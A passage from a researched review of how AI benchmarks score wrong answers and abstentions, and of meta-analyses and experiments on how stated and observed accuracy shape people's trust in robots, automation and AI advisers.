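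### Tests that penalise wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question in established tests include the penalty for a wrong answer, so that models can decide when an answer is worth the risk. The four models in the *Nature* study abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but they were still overconfident. Without the consistency check, all four scored below zero with penalties of 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering.

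Smaller models may barely adjust to the penalty for wrong answers. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised their average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but it fell by 0.8 percentage points. The models were responding to the wording of the instruction and hardly at all to the threshold. A tester who saw only the 91% rate might have concluded that the models could identify the questions they were likely to get wrong.

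Other tests penalize wrong answers without stating the penalty in the prompt. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) evaluates products that retrieve documents before they answer a question. A wrong answer loses 4 points, so answering improves the expected score only at a confidence of 80% or more. The products receive only the questions, so the results show how readily they abstain in normal use. This is more realistic than including the rules in the question, since users rarely state a penalty, but it is a less fair test of whether a model can follow those rules.

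*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge scored by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, with no penalty for abstaining. In the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%. It therefore answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and gave no answer, or a partial one, to the remaining 9%. Even this model, when it didn't give a right answer, gave a wrong one more than half the time.

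Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not fully correct. The rate is about 57% for Fable 5.2 and 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon, which has the lowest. A model can have a low rate without knowing much, since one that never answered would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, a small model, has a rate of 8%.

The size of the penalty for wrong answers can determine which model scores higher. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88% on an earlier version of the test, compared with 43% and 58% for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures imply that Gemini was wrong on about 40% of all questions and Claude on about 33%. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, Gemini leads by roughly 14 points to 10, but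 Claude leads if the penalty is more than about 1.5 points. Choosing between them therefore requires deciding how bad a wrong answer is, which depends on what the user wants the model for.

Scores that discourage guessing can also penalize a model for answering more questions correctly. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% in its overall index and the avoidance of hallucination a weight of 5%. Suppose Fable 5.2 correctly answered another 1% of the questions, all of which it had previously left unanswered. Its accuracy would rise to 80%, but its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%, because the same number of wrong answers would make up a larger share of the questions it didn't answer correctly. With those weights, it would gain 0.10 points for accuracy and lose 0.14 for hallucination, so its overall score would fall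 by about 0.04 points.

### What a near-perfect score establishes

FrontierMath is a very hard mathematics test run by the research group Epoch AI. When its Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last remaining problem that no AI system had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning scores are now too close to the maximum to tell the best systems apart.

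The result is strong evidence of competence. A system that solves nearly all of these problems can do mathematics of this difficulty, and someone who needs such problems solved has good reason to use it. However, the system failed only 2.4% of the test, which gives little evidence of whether it admits that it has no solution or confidently presents a false one. The score also doesn't show how the system would perform on other kinds of work. Factual recall, for example, is still far from saturated, with the leading model scoring 79% on AA-Omniscience.

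Saturation also shows how much a score depends on the choice of questions. Artificial Analysis removed saturated questions from AA-Omniscience for version 1.1, and most models' scores fell even though the models had not changed. A user who compared the old and new scores without knowing this might have thought the models had become less reliable.

People often suspect that models score well because the test questions leaked into their training data. Testers can check for this by keeping some questions private. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found that scores on its public and private questions were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.991) and differed by 0.2 points on average, so leaked questions probably do not explain these results.

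### The case for accuracy

If a hospital tossed a coin to decide whether each skin lesion was malignant, its method would have several of the properties on Wing's list. The error rate would be the same for every group of patients, noise added to an image would not affect the verdict, and anyone could understand the method. If the hospital attached a confidence of 50% to each verdict, the method would also be perfectly calibrated. But the verdicts would be wrong half the time, so no patient should trust them.

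A defender of accuracy can conclude that these other properties do not make up for such frequent errors. Openness about a bad system should put people off it. *Developing AI Trust* likewise says that when a system performs poorly, showing users how it works lowers their trust and so makes it better calibrated.

This is a good argument for requiring a low error rate, but high accuracy does not guarantee one when a system can abstain. In the SimpleQA comparison, GPT-5-mini was right in about 43% of the cases where it gave an answer and o4-mini in about 21%, so neither is reliable enough to consult without checking. Someone who objects to systems that are often wrong should still prefer GPT-5-mini, despite its lower accuracy over all questions.

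The error rate is also not enough by itself, because a system that never answers makes no errors. Users need to know both how often a system answers and how often its answers are right. Moon recommends that tests with stated penalties also report which questions a model answers, because a model may abstain at a sensible rate and still skip the questions it would have got right.

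## What meta-analyses found about performance and trust

Emaminejad and Akhavian cite two meta-analyses, one of trust in robots and one of trust in automation, when they call competence a leading driver of trust. Pooling small studies can reveal a pattern that none of them shows clearly, but it can also make an average of very different results look more precise than it is. In these and later analyses, better performance usually goes with more trust. There is much less evidence that performance matters more than any other factor, and in a large 2025 analysis of AI systems it ranks below several others.

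### Trust in robots

In *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011) looked for studies that measured people's trust in a robot, and report collecting 29 empirical studies published between 1996 and 2010. Ten of these supplied correlations and 11 supplied experimental comparisons between groups; some supplied both.

They sorted the possible influences on trust into robot, human and environmental factors, then divided the robot factors into performance and attributes. Performance included reliability, failure rates and false alarms, but also predictability, behaviour and the level of automation, meaning how much the robot does by itself. Attributes included the robot's personality, how human it seems and how close it is to the person. Human factors included age and attitudes to robots, and environmental factors included culture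 and the type of task.

The meta-analyses report their results as *r* or *d*. A correlation, *r*, measures how closely two things vary together, on a scale from −1 to 1. An *r* of 0 means there is no straight-line relationship, and an *r* of 1 means the two rise together along a perfect straight line. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in one that the other accounts for. The difference between two groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation, is *d*. The standard deviation measures how much individuals typically differ. Hancock and colleagues follow a convention that treats an *r* of 0.10 as small, 0.25 as medium and 0.40 as large. The equivalents for *d* are 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80.

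| Factor | Correlation with trust (*r*) | Studies | Effect in experiments (*d*) | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot performance | 0.34 | 5 | 0.71 | 2 |
| Robot attributes | 0.03 | 5 | 0.47 | 8 |
| Environment | 0.11 | 4 | 0.47 | 5 |
| Human | 0.09 | 7 | −0.02 | 2 |
| All factors | 0.26 | 10 | 0.71 | 11 |

A correlation of 0.34 means that performance accounted for about 12% of the variation in trust. The experimental effect of 0.71 means that, if trust scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the higher-trust group trusted the robot more than about 76% of the people in the other group. For attributes, with an effect of 0.47, the figure is 68%. Hancock and colleagues concluded that performance had the strongest association with trust, though they called performance and attributes together "the primary drivers of trust".

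### What the robot figures rest on

Hancock and colleagues warn that the experimental effect of performance may be unstable because it comes from two studies. A longer US Army report on the same analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Human-Robot Trust* (2011), lists every result and shows that the evidence is weaker still, because only one of the two studies supports the claim that competence raised trust in robots. In that study, Ross (2008), people trusted reliable robots more than unreliable ones, with an average effect of 0.71 over nine comparisons. The other, Tsui, Desai and Yanco (2010), compared slow and fast robot behaviour, and people generally trusted the slow behaviour more. A slow robot may seem safer or easier to predict, but it is not necessarily better at its job.

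The correlation of 0.34 comes from five studies with widely varying results. Tenney, Rogers and Pew (1998) contributed one correlation of 0.86, Biros, Daly and Gunsch (2004) contributed five between 0.48 and 0.69, and Looije, Neerincx and Cnossen (2010) contributed one of 0.20. Ross contributed 11, which average about 0.03. In Kidd and Breazeal (2004), the correlation between reliability and trust was −0.44, so people trusted the more reliable robot less.

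The highest of these correlations, 0.86 from Tenney, Rogers and Pew, concerns the level of automation, which does not measure how well a machine works. The average correlation is about 0.25 when all five studies have equal weight, and about 0.10 without that study. Chance differences between samples explain only about 3% of the variation in the results. By a common rule of thumb, they should explain at least 75% before such studies are treated as estimates of the same effect. Hancock and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.43 for the pooled correlation, but an interval that allowed for this much disagreement would be far wider.

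Hancock and colleagues used Ross's study in both halves of their analysis. Its nine correlations between reliability and trust average about zero, but its nine group comparisons average 0.71, so the apparent importance of reliability depended on which statistic they took from the study.

The figures for the other factors are no more reliable. An average can be close to zero because nothing had an effect or because large effects in opposite directions cancelled out. The experimental figure for attributes, 0.47, combines comparisons of different types of robot, some of which found negative effects, with comparisons between a robot in the room and one on a screen or at a distance. In all three studies of physical presence, people trusted the nearby robot more. Their average effect is about 0.95, so presence, measured separately, would rank above performance.

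The near-zero effect of human factors (−0.02) is also misleading. It combines one study in which men and women trusted a robot about equally (0.01) with another in which young adults trusted robots much more than older adults (−0.88). These could average −0.02 only if the gender study carried about 97% of the weight.

Hancock and colleagues left out studies of decision aids because robots can move and act on their surroundings, so their results do not cover a radiologist's image classifier or a system that recommends whom to hire. They also note that researchers had measured trust almost entirely with a single questionnaire after a particular interaction. Such a rating cannot show whether a robot's performance sustains trust over months of work.

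Performance may well still be important to trust in robots, since Ross's comparisons are substantial and eight of the nine point the same way. But the analysis gives little support for ranking performance above every other factor.

### Later analyses of automation and robots

Schaefer, Chen and colleagues extended the work to automation in general in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016). They analyzed 164 group comparisons from 30 studies and 63 correlations from 16 studies. They reported the group comparisons as *g*, a version of *d* adjusted for small samples.

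Schaefer and colleagues found that factors concerning the machine had an average effect on trust of 0.53 in the group comparisons, and factors concerning the person had an effect of 0.49. The correlations were further apart, at 0.41 and 0.16. The correlations therefore support the usual ranking of the machine above the person, but in the group comparisons the person mattered almost as much. The figures for the machine also cover more than its performance, so they alone cannot show that competence mattered most. The researchers had too few results to estimate the effect of the environment.

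*Evolving Trust in Robots* (2021), an update of the robot analysis, confirmed that robot, human and contextual factors all affect trust. It again found that the robot's features had more impact than the person's, according to Koren, Feingold Polak and Levy-Tzedek (2022) in *Extended Interviews with Stroke Patients Over a Long-Term Rehabilitation*. This time, human factors also had a significant effect. One of them was satisfaction with the interaction, which is hard to separate from performance because people are more likely to be satisfied with a robot that works.

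In *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues pooled 36 results from 21 studies published between 2011 and mid-2020. They grouped the results by what made the participants vulnerable: relying on a robot without knowing how competent it was, giving it sensitive information, playing an economic game with it, or working close to a large, heavy machine. After removing outliers, they found an average effect on trust of 0.49 where competence was uncertain, 0.26 for both sensitive information and economic games, and 0.13 for large robots. They concluded that researchers who want to build trust should concentrate on improving performance.

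Their data do not support this advice very well. The differences between the four groups were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.53). More importantly, most studies in the competence group varied whether the robot looked at people or away from them, which voice it used, or whether people dealt with a robot or a tablet, rather than how well the robot performed. One study did compare an algorithm that learned with one that did not, and found a very large effect (3.03), but McKenna and colleagues excluded it as an outlier. The figure of 0.49 therefore reflects what builds trust when people are unsure of a robot's competence, and provides little evidence about the effect of greater competence.

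### Trust in AI

In *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Kaplan and colleagues examined 65 articles on chatbots, robots, automated vehicles and plain algorithms. Reliability predicted trust, as did human-like qualities, the user's characteristics and the context. They note that some of the factors they identified "have no bearing on AI performance". Developers could therefore raise trust in a system without improving its performance.

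Yu (2025) pooled 592 results from 120 studies of trust in AI in *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context*. The table shows average correlations that Yu corrected for imprecise measurement. This correction usually makes correlations somewhat larger. Social influence means how far people believe that others important to them think they should use AI.

| Factor | Average correlation with trust | 95% confidence interval |
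|---|---|---|
| Perceived ability of the AI | 0.70 | 0.61 to 0.79 |
| Attitude to technology | 0.65 | 0.37 to 0.93 |
| Social influence | 0.57 | 0.49 to 0.65 |
| Quality of the AI's information | 0.37 | 0.26 to 0.48 |
| Human-like qualities | 0.32 | 0.22 to 0.42 |
| Quality of the interaction | 0.31 | 0.10 to 0.53 |
| Transparency | 0.26 | 0.21 to 0.31 |
| Performance | 0.24 | 0.18 to 0.30 |

Performance, which here means the AI's competence at its assigned task, has the smallest correlation with trust of the five AI system features in the table. This ranking may understate the importance of competence. When a system's job is to provide information, the quality of that information is a large part of its competence, so Yu's categories may split one cause of trust into two. The confidence intervals for the five features also overlap, so their order is uncertain. But even information quality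 has a smaller correlation with trust than social influence does, and the intervals for those two do not overlap.

The correlation between performance and trust varies widely between settings. Yu estimates that the true correlation lies between −0.09 and 0.56 in 80% of settings, so in some of them better performance does not go with more trust. The average correlation was 0.40 in offline studies and 0.21 in online ones. Yu's search ended in April 2023, before many researchers had published work on ChatGPT and similar systems, and Yu leaves open whether people judge those systems in the same way.

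Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, studied people's acceptance of AI in place of a human, using 287 results from 136 studies with more than 119,000 participants. Capability affected acceptance, but so did the AI's role, the range of its expertise and how human it seemed. They also describe a meta-analysis of 442 results by Qin and colleagues, which explains people's choice between AI and humans by how capable they believe the AI is and whether they believe the task calls for personalised treatment. On this account, people may turn down a system they consider highly competent because they want individual attention. Acceptance is broader than trust, however, since it covers both favourable attitudes and decisions to use a system, and someone might use a system they distrust because it is cheap or convenient.

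Machine-related factors still rank above human-related ones in the analyses of robots and, by a smaller margin, of automation. In Yu's results for AI, performance does not rank first. The evidence is too thin to tell whether this reflects a real difference between the technologies, because the analysts sorted the factors differently and pooled different kinds of studies.

### Perceived ability and actual performance

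In Yu's figures, people's opinion of a system's ability accounts for about half the variation in their trust (0.70² = 0.49), while the system's performance accounts for about 6%. The larger figure is weak evidence that competence drives trust, because it comes from a correlation between two opinions, often collected from the same people in the same questionnaire.

Such a correlation can arise in several ways. People may trust a system because they think it is competent, or their existing trust may lead them to see it as competent. People who like technology may also rate the system highly on everything. Part of the correlation may come from trust questionnaires that include questions about reliability.

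Experiments avoid most of these difficulties when researchers set the system's performance and randomly assign people to different versions. In Yu's analysis, the correlation between performance and trust was 0.36 in correlational studies but only 0.15 in experiments. With two groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.15 corresponds to a *d* of about 0.30, less than half the 0.71 that Hancock and colleagues reported for robots. If trust follows a bell curve in both groups, the average user of the better system would trust it more than about 62% of the other group trust theirs.

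Performance may affect trust more in ordinary use than in experiments. Participants may see only a few outputs before they rate a system, and may not notice that it performs somewhat better or worse than another version would. Daily users have more chances to notice. But they can also choose which systems to keep using, so a survey of satisfied users would tend to show high performance and high trust together, whether or not one caused the other.

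### Why the strongest predictor can change

Researchers can change which factor looks strongest by choosing how widely to vary each one. Suppose people rate their trust from 0 to 100, and the ratings have a standard deviation of 20. Suppose also that each extra percentage point of accuracy raises the average rating by half a point, and that a friendly voice raises it by 10 points.

| Comparison | Difference in trust | *d* |
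|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate against 60% accurate | 15 points | 0.75 |
| 80% accurate against 70% accurate | 5 points | 0.25 |
| Friendly voice against neutral voice | 10 points | 0.50 |

A researcher who compares systems with accuracies of 60% and 90% will conclude that accuracy affects trust more than a friendly voice does, while another who compares 70% with 80% will conclude the opposite, although people respond to accuracy in the same way in both experiments. The average *d* in a meta-analysis of such experiments therefore depends on which accuracies the researchers chose to compare. To compare accuracy fairly with other features, researchers would need to report how much trust changes for each percentage point of accuracy, but a friendly voice or a human-like face has no similar unit.

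Correlational studies have the same problem. If everyone in a survey uses the same very reliable system, its performance barely differs between them and cannot explain much of the difference in their trust. Performance could still be essential, since they might all stop trusting the system if it began to fail. Factors such as age and attitude to technology differ between users of any system, so surveys of this kind are more likely to link them to trust.

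A meta-analysis can also rank only factors that enough studies have measured. Hancock and colleagues found little or no usable research on the effects of training, workload or experience operating robots. Yu had fewer than three results for each feature of the wider context except social influence, so the ranking omits leadership and workplace culture. Some of these factors might matter more than performance, or might be trivial.

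The results also depend on how analysts group factors. Counting slow movement as part of performance helped produce the effect of 0.71 for robots. Separating the quality of an AI's information from its performance may have lowered performance's rank on Yu's list. The rankings are therefore most useful for seeing what researchers have tested, and are a poor guide to what a developer should improve, because that depends on how far the system falls short on each factor and how much each improvement would cost.

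### Stated trust and reliance

Most of these figures are based on what people say about a machine. In 2011, Hancock and colleagues doubted that people who say they trust a robot will always act that way, and recommended that researchers measure behaviour as well. Of the 21 robot studies that McKenna and colleagues pooled, nine still used only questionnaires, nine combined questionnaires with measures of behaviour, and three measured only behaviour.

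In studies that measured both, Yu found an average correlation of 0.26 between people's attitude of trust and their trusting behaviour, such as following a system's advice. The attitude accounted for about 7% of the variation in behaviour. It correlated more strongly with what people said they intended to do (0.40). Its correlation with behaviour varied widely between settings, with an 80% range of −0.09 to 0.61, so a trust questionnaire may predict reliance fairly well in some settings and not at all in others.

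Several other correlations depended on how the researchers had measured trust.

| Factor | Correlation with trust as an attitude | Correlation with trust as behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| AI performance | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Whether an AI or a human did the task | 0.07 | 0.47 |
| Age | −0.06 | 0.13 |

Performance was twice as strongly related to people's stated trust as to their behaviour. Whether they were dealing with an AI or a human hardly affected their stated trust but was strongly related to their behaviour. Older people expressed slightly less trust in AI than younger people did, yet acted as if they trusted it slightly more. These contrasts are only suggestive, because Yu's formal test did not find a statistically significant effect of the type of measure. Classifying the studies was also difficult, because some questionnaires mix statements about a system's reliability with others about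 whether the person would trust it in future.

If performance affected reliance only through trust, the correlation between performance and reliance should be roughly the product of trust's correlations with each, 0.28 × 0.26, or about 0.07. The observed correlation is 0.14, so performance may also affect reliance in other ways, though the figures come from different sets of studies and are too imprecise to settle the matter. For example, people can check an answer, see that it is right and accept it without trusting the system any more than before.

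Raees and Papangelis argue that trust ratings cannot show whether people rely on AI appropriately. A rating sums up a general impression, while reliance involves a separate decision about each output. People may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, without assessing its advice, or distrust a system they have to use anyway. Of the 22 studies they reviewed, 20 collected both subjective ratings and objective measures of reliance, so researchers often have the data to compare the two. But the participants were mostly novices, and the gap between ratings and reliance may be different among professionals who use a system every day.

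All this is compatible with the claim about competence, because the claim concerns an attitude and Lee and See never expected the attitude to determine behaviour. But the divergence between attitude and behaviour weakens a common reason for caring about the claim. When a company improves its system, a rise in trust ratings does not show that staff will use the system more, and staff may be using it more even if the ratings stay flat.

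High trust ratings can even be a warning sign. In the two articles Yu found that related trust in AI to people's own performance on a task, those who trusted the AI more tended to do worse (an average correlation of −0.38). In one of them, by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), people chose ingredients for nutritious meals with an AI's help, and those who trusted it more relied more on its incorrect predictions.

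## Experiments that vary a machine's stated and observed accuracy

It is difficult to vary a machine's accuracy alone, because a more accurate model gives different answers. If people follow it more often, they may be responding to its record or may just find its answers more convincing. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, avoided this problem by showing people identical predictions and changing only what they knew about the model.

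### Predicting second dates

Participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, worked through 40 real speed-dating encounters from an earlier study. For each one, they read about the two people, what one of them wanted in a partner and how that person had rated the other. They predicted whether that person would want to see the other again, then saw a model's yes-or-no prediction and could change their answer. The original daters had recorded their decisions, so the researchers could score every prediction.

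In the first experiment, which had 1,994 participants, the researchers told some people that the model's accuracy on earlier data was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, and gave others no figure. All four figures were true, because the researchers had built four models that reached these accuracies on 500 held-out cases but made the same predictions for the 40 encounters.

After 20 encounters, a feedback screen showed participants their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80%. It did not show which predictions had been wrong, so the "observed accuracy" in these experiments is a summary of recent cases.

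Yin and colleagues measured how often people followed the model in two ways. The agreement fraction is the share of all cases in which a person's final answer matched the model's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the model's answer. Someone who disagrees with the model at first on 8 of 20 cases and switches on 2 of them has an agreement fraction of 70% and a switch fraction of 25%. Both fractions measure reliance, though the researchers call them measures of trust. At the end, participants also rated from 1 to 10 how much they had trusted the model during each half.

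### The effect of stated accuracy

Before the feedback screen, people told that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more than the others did. Stated accuracy explained 3.6% of the variance in the agreement fraction and 6.1% of the variance in the switch fraction. After the feedback, it explained only 0.7% and 1.4%. The share of variance it explained in self-reported trust fell similarly, from 4.9% to 0.8%.

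These shares are small, partly because people differ so much in how readily they change their minds, but they are not small compared with other results in this field. In the experiments that Yu pooled, the average correlation between performance and trust was 0.15, which corresponds to about 2% of the variance.

Because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random and showed them identical predictions, the stated accuracy must have caused the difference. Before the feedback, people told that the model was 60% or 70% accurate behaved much like those told nothing, and people told 90% behaved much like those told 95%, so the effect was not proportional to the stated figure. These results suggest that improving a model's accuracy from 90% to 95% may not change how often people follow it, even though it halves the errors.

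In the first experiment, everyone received $1.50, and half the participants could earn another 10 cents for each correct answer, up to $4. Yin and colleagues found no significant effect of the bonus.

In the second experiment, 757 people were told that the model's accuracy was either 60% or 90%. The model was right on either 55% or all of the first 20 cases. When it had been right on all 20, people told 90% still followed it more in the second half than those told 60%. There was no significant difference between the two groups when it had scored 55%.

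### The effect of observed accuracy

The third experiment, with 1,042 participants, tested observed accuracy directly. Participants were told that the model was 50% or 90% accurate, and it then scored 55%, 80% or 100% on the first 20 cases. In the second half everyone saw the same predictions, 80% of which were right. At both levels of stated accuracy, people followed the model more, and said they trusted it more, if it had done better in the first half.

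In the second half, the model was right four times out of five, but people who had seen it do badly earlier rejected more of its advice than others who received the same advice. They got no feedback in the second half, so they could not know that the model had become more accurate.

Stated accuracy also affected how often people followed the model in this experiment, even when the model had scored only 55%. Yin and colleagues suspect that the second experiment missed this effect because 60% and 90% are closer together than 50% and 90%.

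The probability of each score helps in judging whether people gave the stated and observed accuracy sensible weight. Suppose the 20 cases were a random sample of the kind used to test the model. A model with a true accuracy of 90% would get 16 or fewer right about 13% of the time, so a score of 80% is quite compatible with a stated accuracy of 90%. Yet in the first experiment, the influence of the stated figure fell by more than three quarters after people saw that score. A model with a true accuracy of 60% would get all 20 right only about four times in 100,000. People who had been told 60% should therefore have concluded that the figure did not apply to these cases, but they still followed the perfect model less than people who had been told 90%.

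Participants seem to have given too much weight to 20 cases when these fitted the stated accuracy, and too little when they contradicted it. Yin and colleagues think it is probably desirable to weight recent cases heavily when the test data differ substantially from real use, but warn that a few early errors could put people off an accurate model.

### Comparing the model with oneself

In the first experiment, people in all ten groups (five levels of stated accuracy, with or without a bonus) followed the model more after the feedback than before. Yin and colleagues considered three explanations for this increase.

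People told that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more after learning that it had scored 80%. If they had been comparing its observed accuracy with its stated accuracy, they should have followed it less.

Participants might instead have compared their own accuracy with the model's stated accuracy. To test this, the researchers looked at people who had done better than the stated figure of 60% or 70% but worse than the model's actual 80%. If these people had been comparing themselves with the stated figure, they should have lost trust. Instead, among those told 60%, the switch fraction rose by 15 percentage points without the bonus and 11 with it.

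The remaining explanation is that people compared their own accuracy with the model's observed accuracy, and trusted it more when it had done better than they had. This fits the data except in one group, which was told the model was 90% accurate and then saw it score 55%. In that group, even people who had scored below 55% did not follow the model significantly more afterwards, perhaps because the gap between its stated and observed accuracy lowered their trust.

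The evidence for this explanation is weaker than that for the effects of accuracy, because the researchers did not assign people to do well or badly. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants matched or beat the model in the first half, which left few people whose trust should have fallen. The study also had no group without a feedback screen, so some of the increase could have come from practice or fatigue.

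If the explanation is right, the effect of a machine's accuracy on trust depends on how accurate the user is. Someone who scores 60% on a task would come to trust an 80% accurate model more, while someone who scores 90% would come to trust it less. Yin and colleagues suggest that people should try a task themselves before using a model, so that they can compare its accuracy with their own.

### When the model also reports its confidence

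Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, used the speed-dating task to study how people respond when they see both a model's overall accuracy and a confidence score for each prediction. Their 1,224 participants saw a stated accuracy of 60% or 90%, an observed accuracy of 55% or 95%, and confidence scores that were either all between 0.5 and 0.8 or all between 0.8 and 1. After each case, participants estimated how likely the model's prediction was to be right.

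The table shows the effects after the feedback screen, when all participants saw the same yes-or-no predictions. The effects are in standard deviations (*d*).

| Measure | Higher confidence | Higher stated accuracy | Higher observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that predictions are right | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Agreement fraction | No clear effect | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Switch fraction | No clear effect | 0.19 | 0.75 |
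| Self-reported trust | No clear effect | 0.10 (uncertain) | 0.77 |

Higher confidence scores made participants think the model's predictions were more likely to be right, but did not lead them to follow the model more. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people may treat accuracy as a fact and confidence as only an estimate. They also think the effect on belief could be an artefact, because participants gave their estimates on a scale from 0 to 1 just after seeing a confidence score on the same scale, and may have used that score as a starting point.

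Observed accuracy had the largest effect on behaviour. It varied more than stated accuracy did (by 40 percentage points rather than 30), but even per percentage point it had about three times as much effect on switching. A high stated accuracy made people switch more and report more trust only if they had also seen the model perform well.

Each participant in the experiment saw only high confidence scores or only low ones, so the comparison is between models that report high confidence in every prediction and models that report lower confidence. The experiment therefore does not show that people ignore confidence when choosing which of a model's predictions to follow. Experiments that vary confidence from case to case at a fixed accuracy test that question better.

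In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 participants to judge whether written accounts of events such as operations and car accidents were true, with advice from a fictitious lie detector that was 54% or 89% accurate. Participants followed the more accurate detector more closely, although they tended to move away from its most confident verdicts, especially accusations of lying. Their involvement either made the judgements worse than the detector's alone or made no difference, so they did not rely on the better detector enough to gain the benefit of its accuracy.

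Loconte and colleagues excluded 52 of the 493 people they had recruited because they failed to pick out the detector's accuracy from six options at the end. A stated figure cannot influence someone who has not taken it in, so it may affect ordinary users less than it affected the participants who passed this check.

### Language models with good and bad records

A language model can argue for its answer, which might make its errors harder to notice. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer 30 questions on topics such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers instructed the model to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was true. In the first four conversations, the model was either always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth,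 it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether it changed the participant's mind.

In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the final conversation, the model persuaded 95% of those for whom it had always been right, 80% of those for whom it had been right half the time and 61% of those for whom it had always been wrong. In the second experiment, 128 students had the same kinds of conversation but never learned the correct answers. The corresponding figures were 90%, 88% and 89%, so the model's record made no detectable difference.

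The participants had been unsure of their answers to these final questions. A third experiment, with 420 students, used questions they had answered correctly with an average confidence of 95%, and the model always argued for the wrong answer. The researchers also randomly assigned students to receive feedback or not, and gave some of them a one-line hint instead of a conversation. The table shows how many students gave up their correct answer.

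| | Model had always been right | Model had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, a good record made people much more likely to follow the model. Without feedback, the differences in both rows were small enough to be due to chance. Conversation was more persuasive than a hint overall, but the record also mattered for hints. This suggests that people can learn from a source's results without having any rapport with it.

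The 67% is a high rate of over-reliance, but these people had good reason to follow the model, because they had just learned that it was right about two questions on which they had been confidently wrong. Such a record also makes the model's next error more harmful, since people are more likely to accept it.

People without feedback were still somewhat sensitive to whether the model was right. When it disagreed with them in the first four conversations of the third experiment, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong. But hearing the weaker arguments did not make them more wary of the model later. In the second experiment, students judged the model that had always been right to be wrong less often than the other two, yet they followed all three about equally.

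Reliance mostly started high and fell when feedback revealed errors, although Jones and colleagues had expected people to start cautiously and gain trust in the model as they saw it succeed. The first two experiments fit this pattern. The model that had always been wrong persuaded 89% of people without feedback and 61% with it, while feedback made little difference for the model that had always been right (90% without, 95% with). In the third experiment, however, the model that had always been right persuaded only 38% of people in conversation without feedback, compared with 67% with it, so confirmed successes also seem to increase trust.

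In a fourth experiment, everyone received feedback and the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant. In the final conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people when all its earlier answers had been right and 55% when half had been. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants were not told which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 identified it as an AI. They may have thought a machine's record was a better guide to its next answer than a person's. However, GPT-5's messages were also about four times as long, which may also explain why the results differed between the two kinds of adviser.

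### Pilots and drone operators

Scielzo and Lin (2025) used a more realistic setting in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*. In an F-16 simulator, 14 military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience directed four uncrewed aircraft against enemy air defences. Each mission contained five radar signals that could be real targets or decoys. The system combined the aircraft's sensor data and recommended which signals to attack, and participants learned from a report after each decision whether they had been right.

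Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 throughout each mission. Their average rating was 3.82 in missions where the recommendations were good, or good at first, and 2.37 in missions where they were bad, or bad at first. Participants also complied with more of the recommendations and identified more of the signals correctly in the first group of missions.

Scielzo and Lin conclude that early accuracy anchors trust, since later changes within a mission made no significant difference. This conclusion is less secure than the main result. According to their text, one mission had three good recommendations followed by two bad ones, and another had three bad ones followed by two good ones, so the mission that began well also had more good recommendations in total. Their design table also gives a different order from the text for two of the four missions, which makes it hard to tell exactly what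 participants saw.

A system's speed can matter as well as its accuracy. In Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, 17 people watched a simulated drone flight in poor light and decided whether objects on the ground were targets. One AI assistant answered immediately and was 78% accurate. Another took 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was 90% accurate.

| | Fast assistant (78% accurate) | Slow assistant (90% accurate) |
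|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy when the assistant was right | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| People's accuracy when the assistant was wrong | 50.2% | 61.1% |

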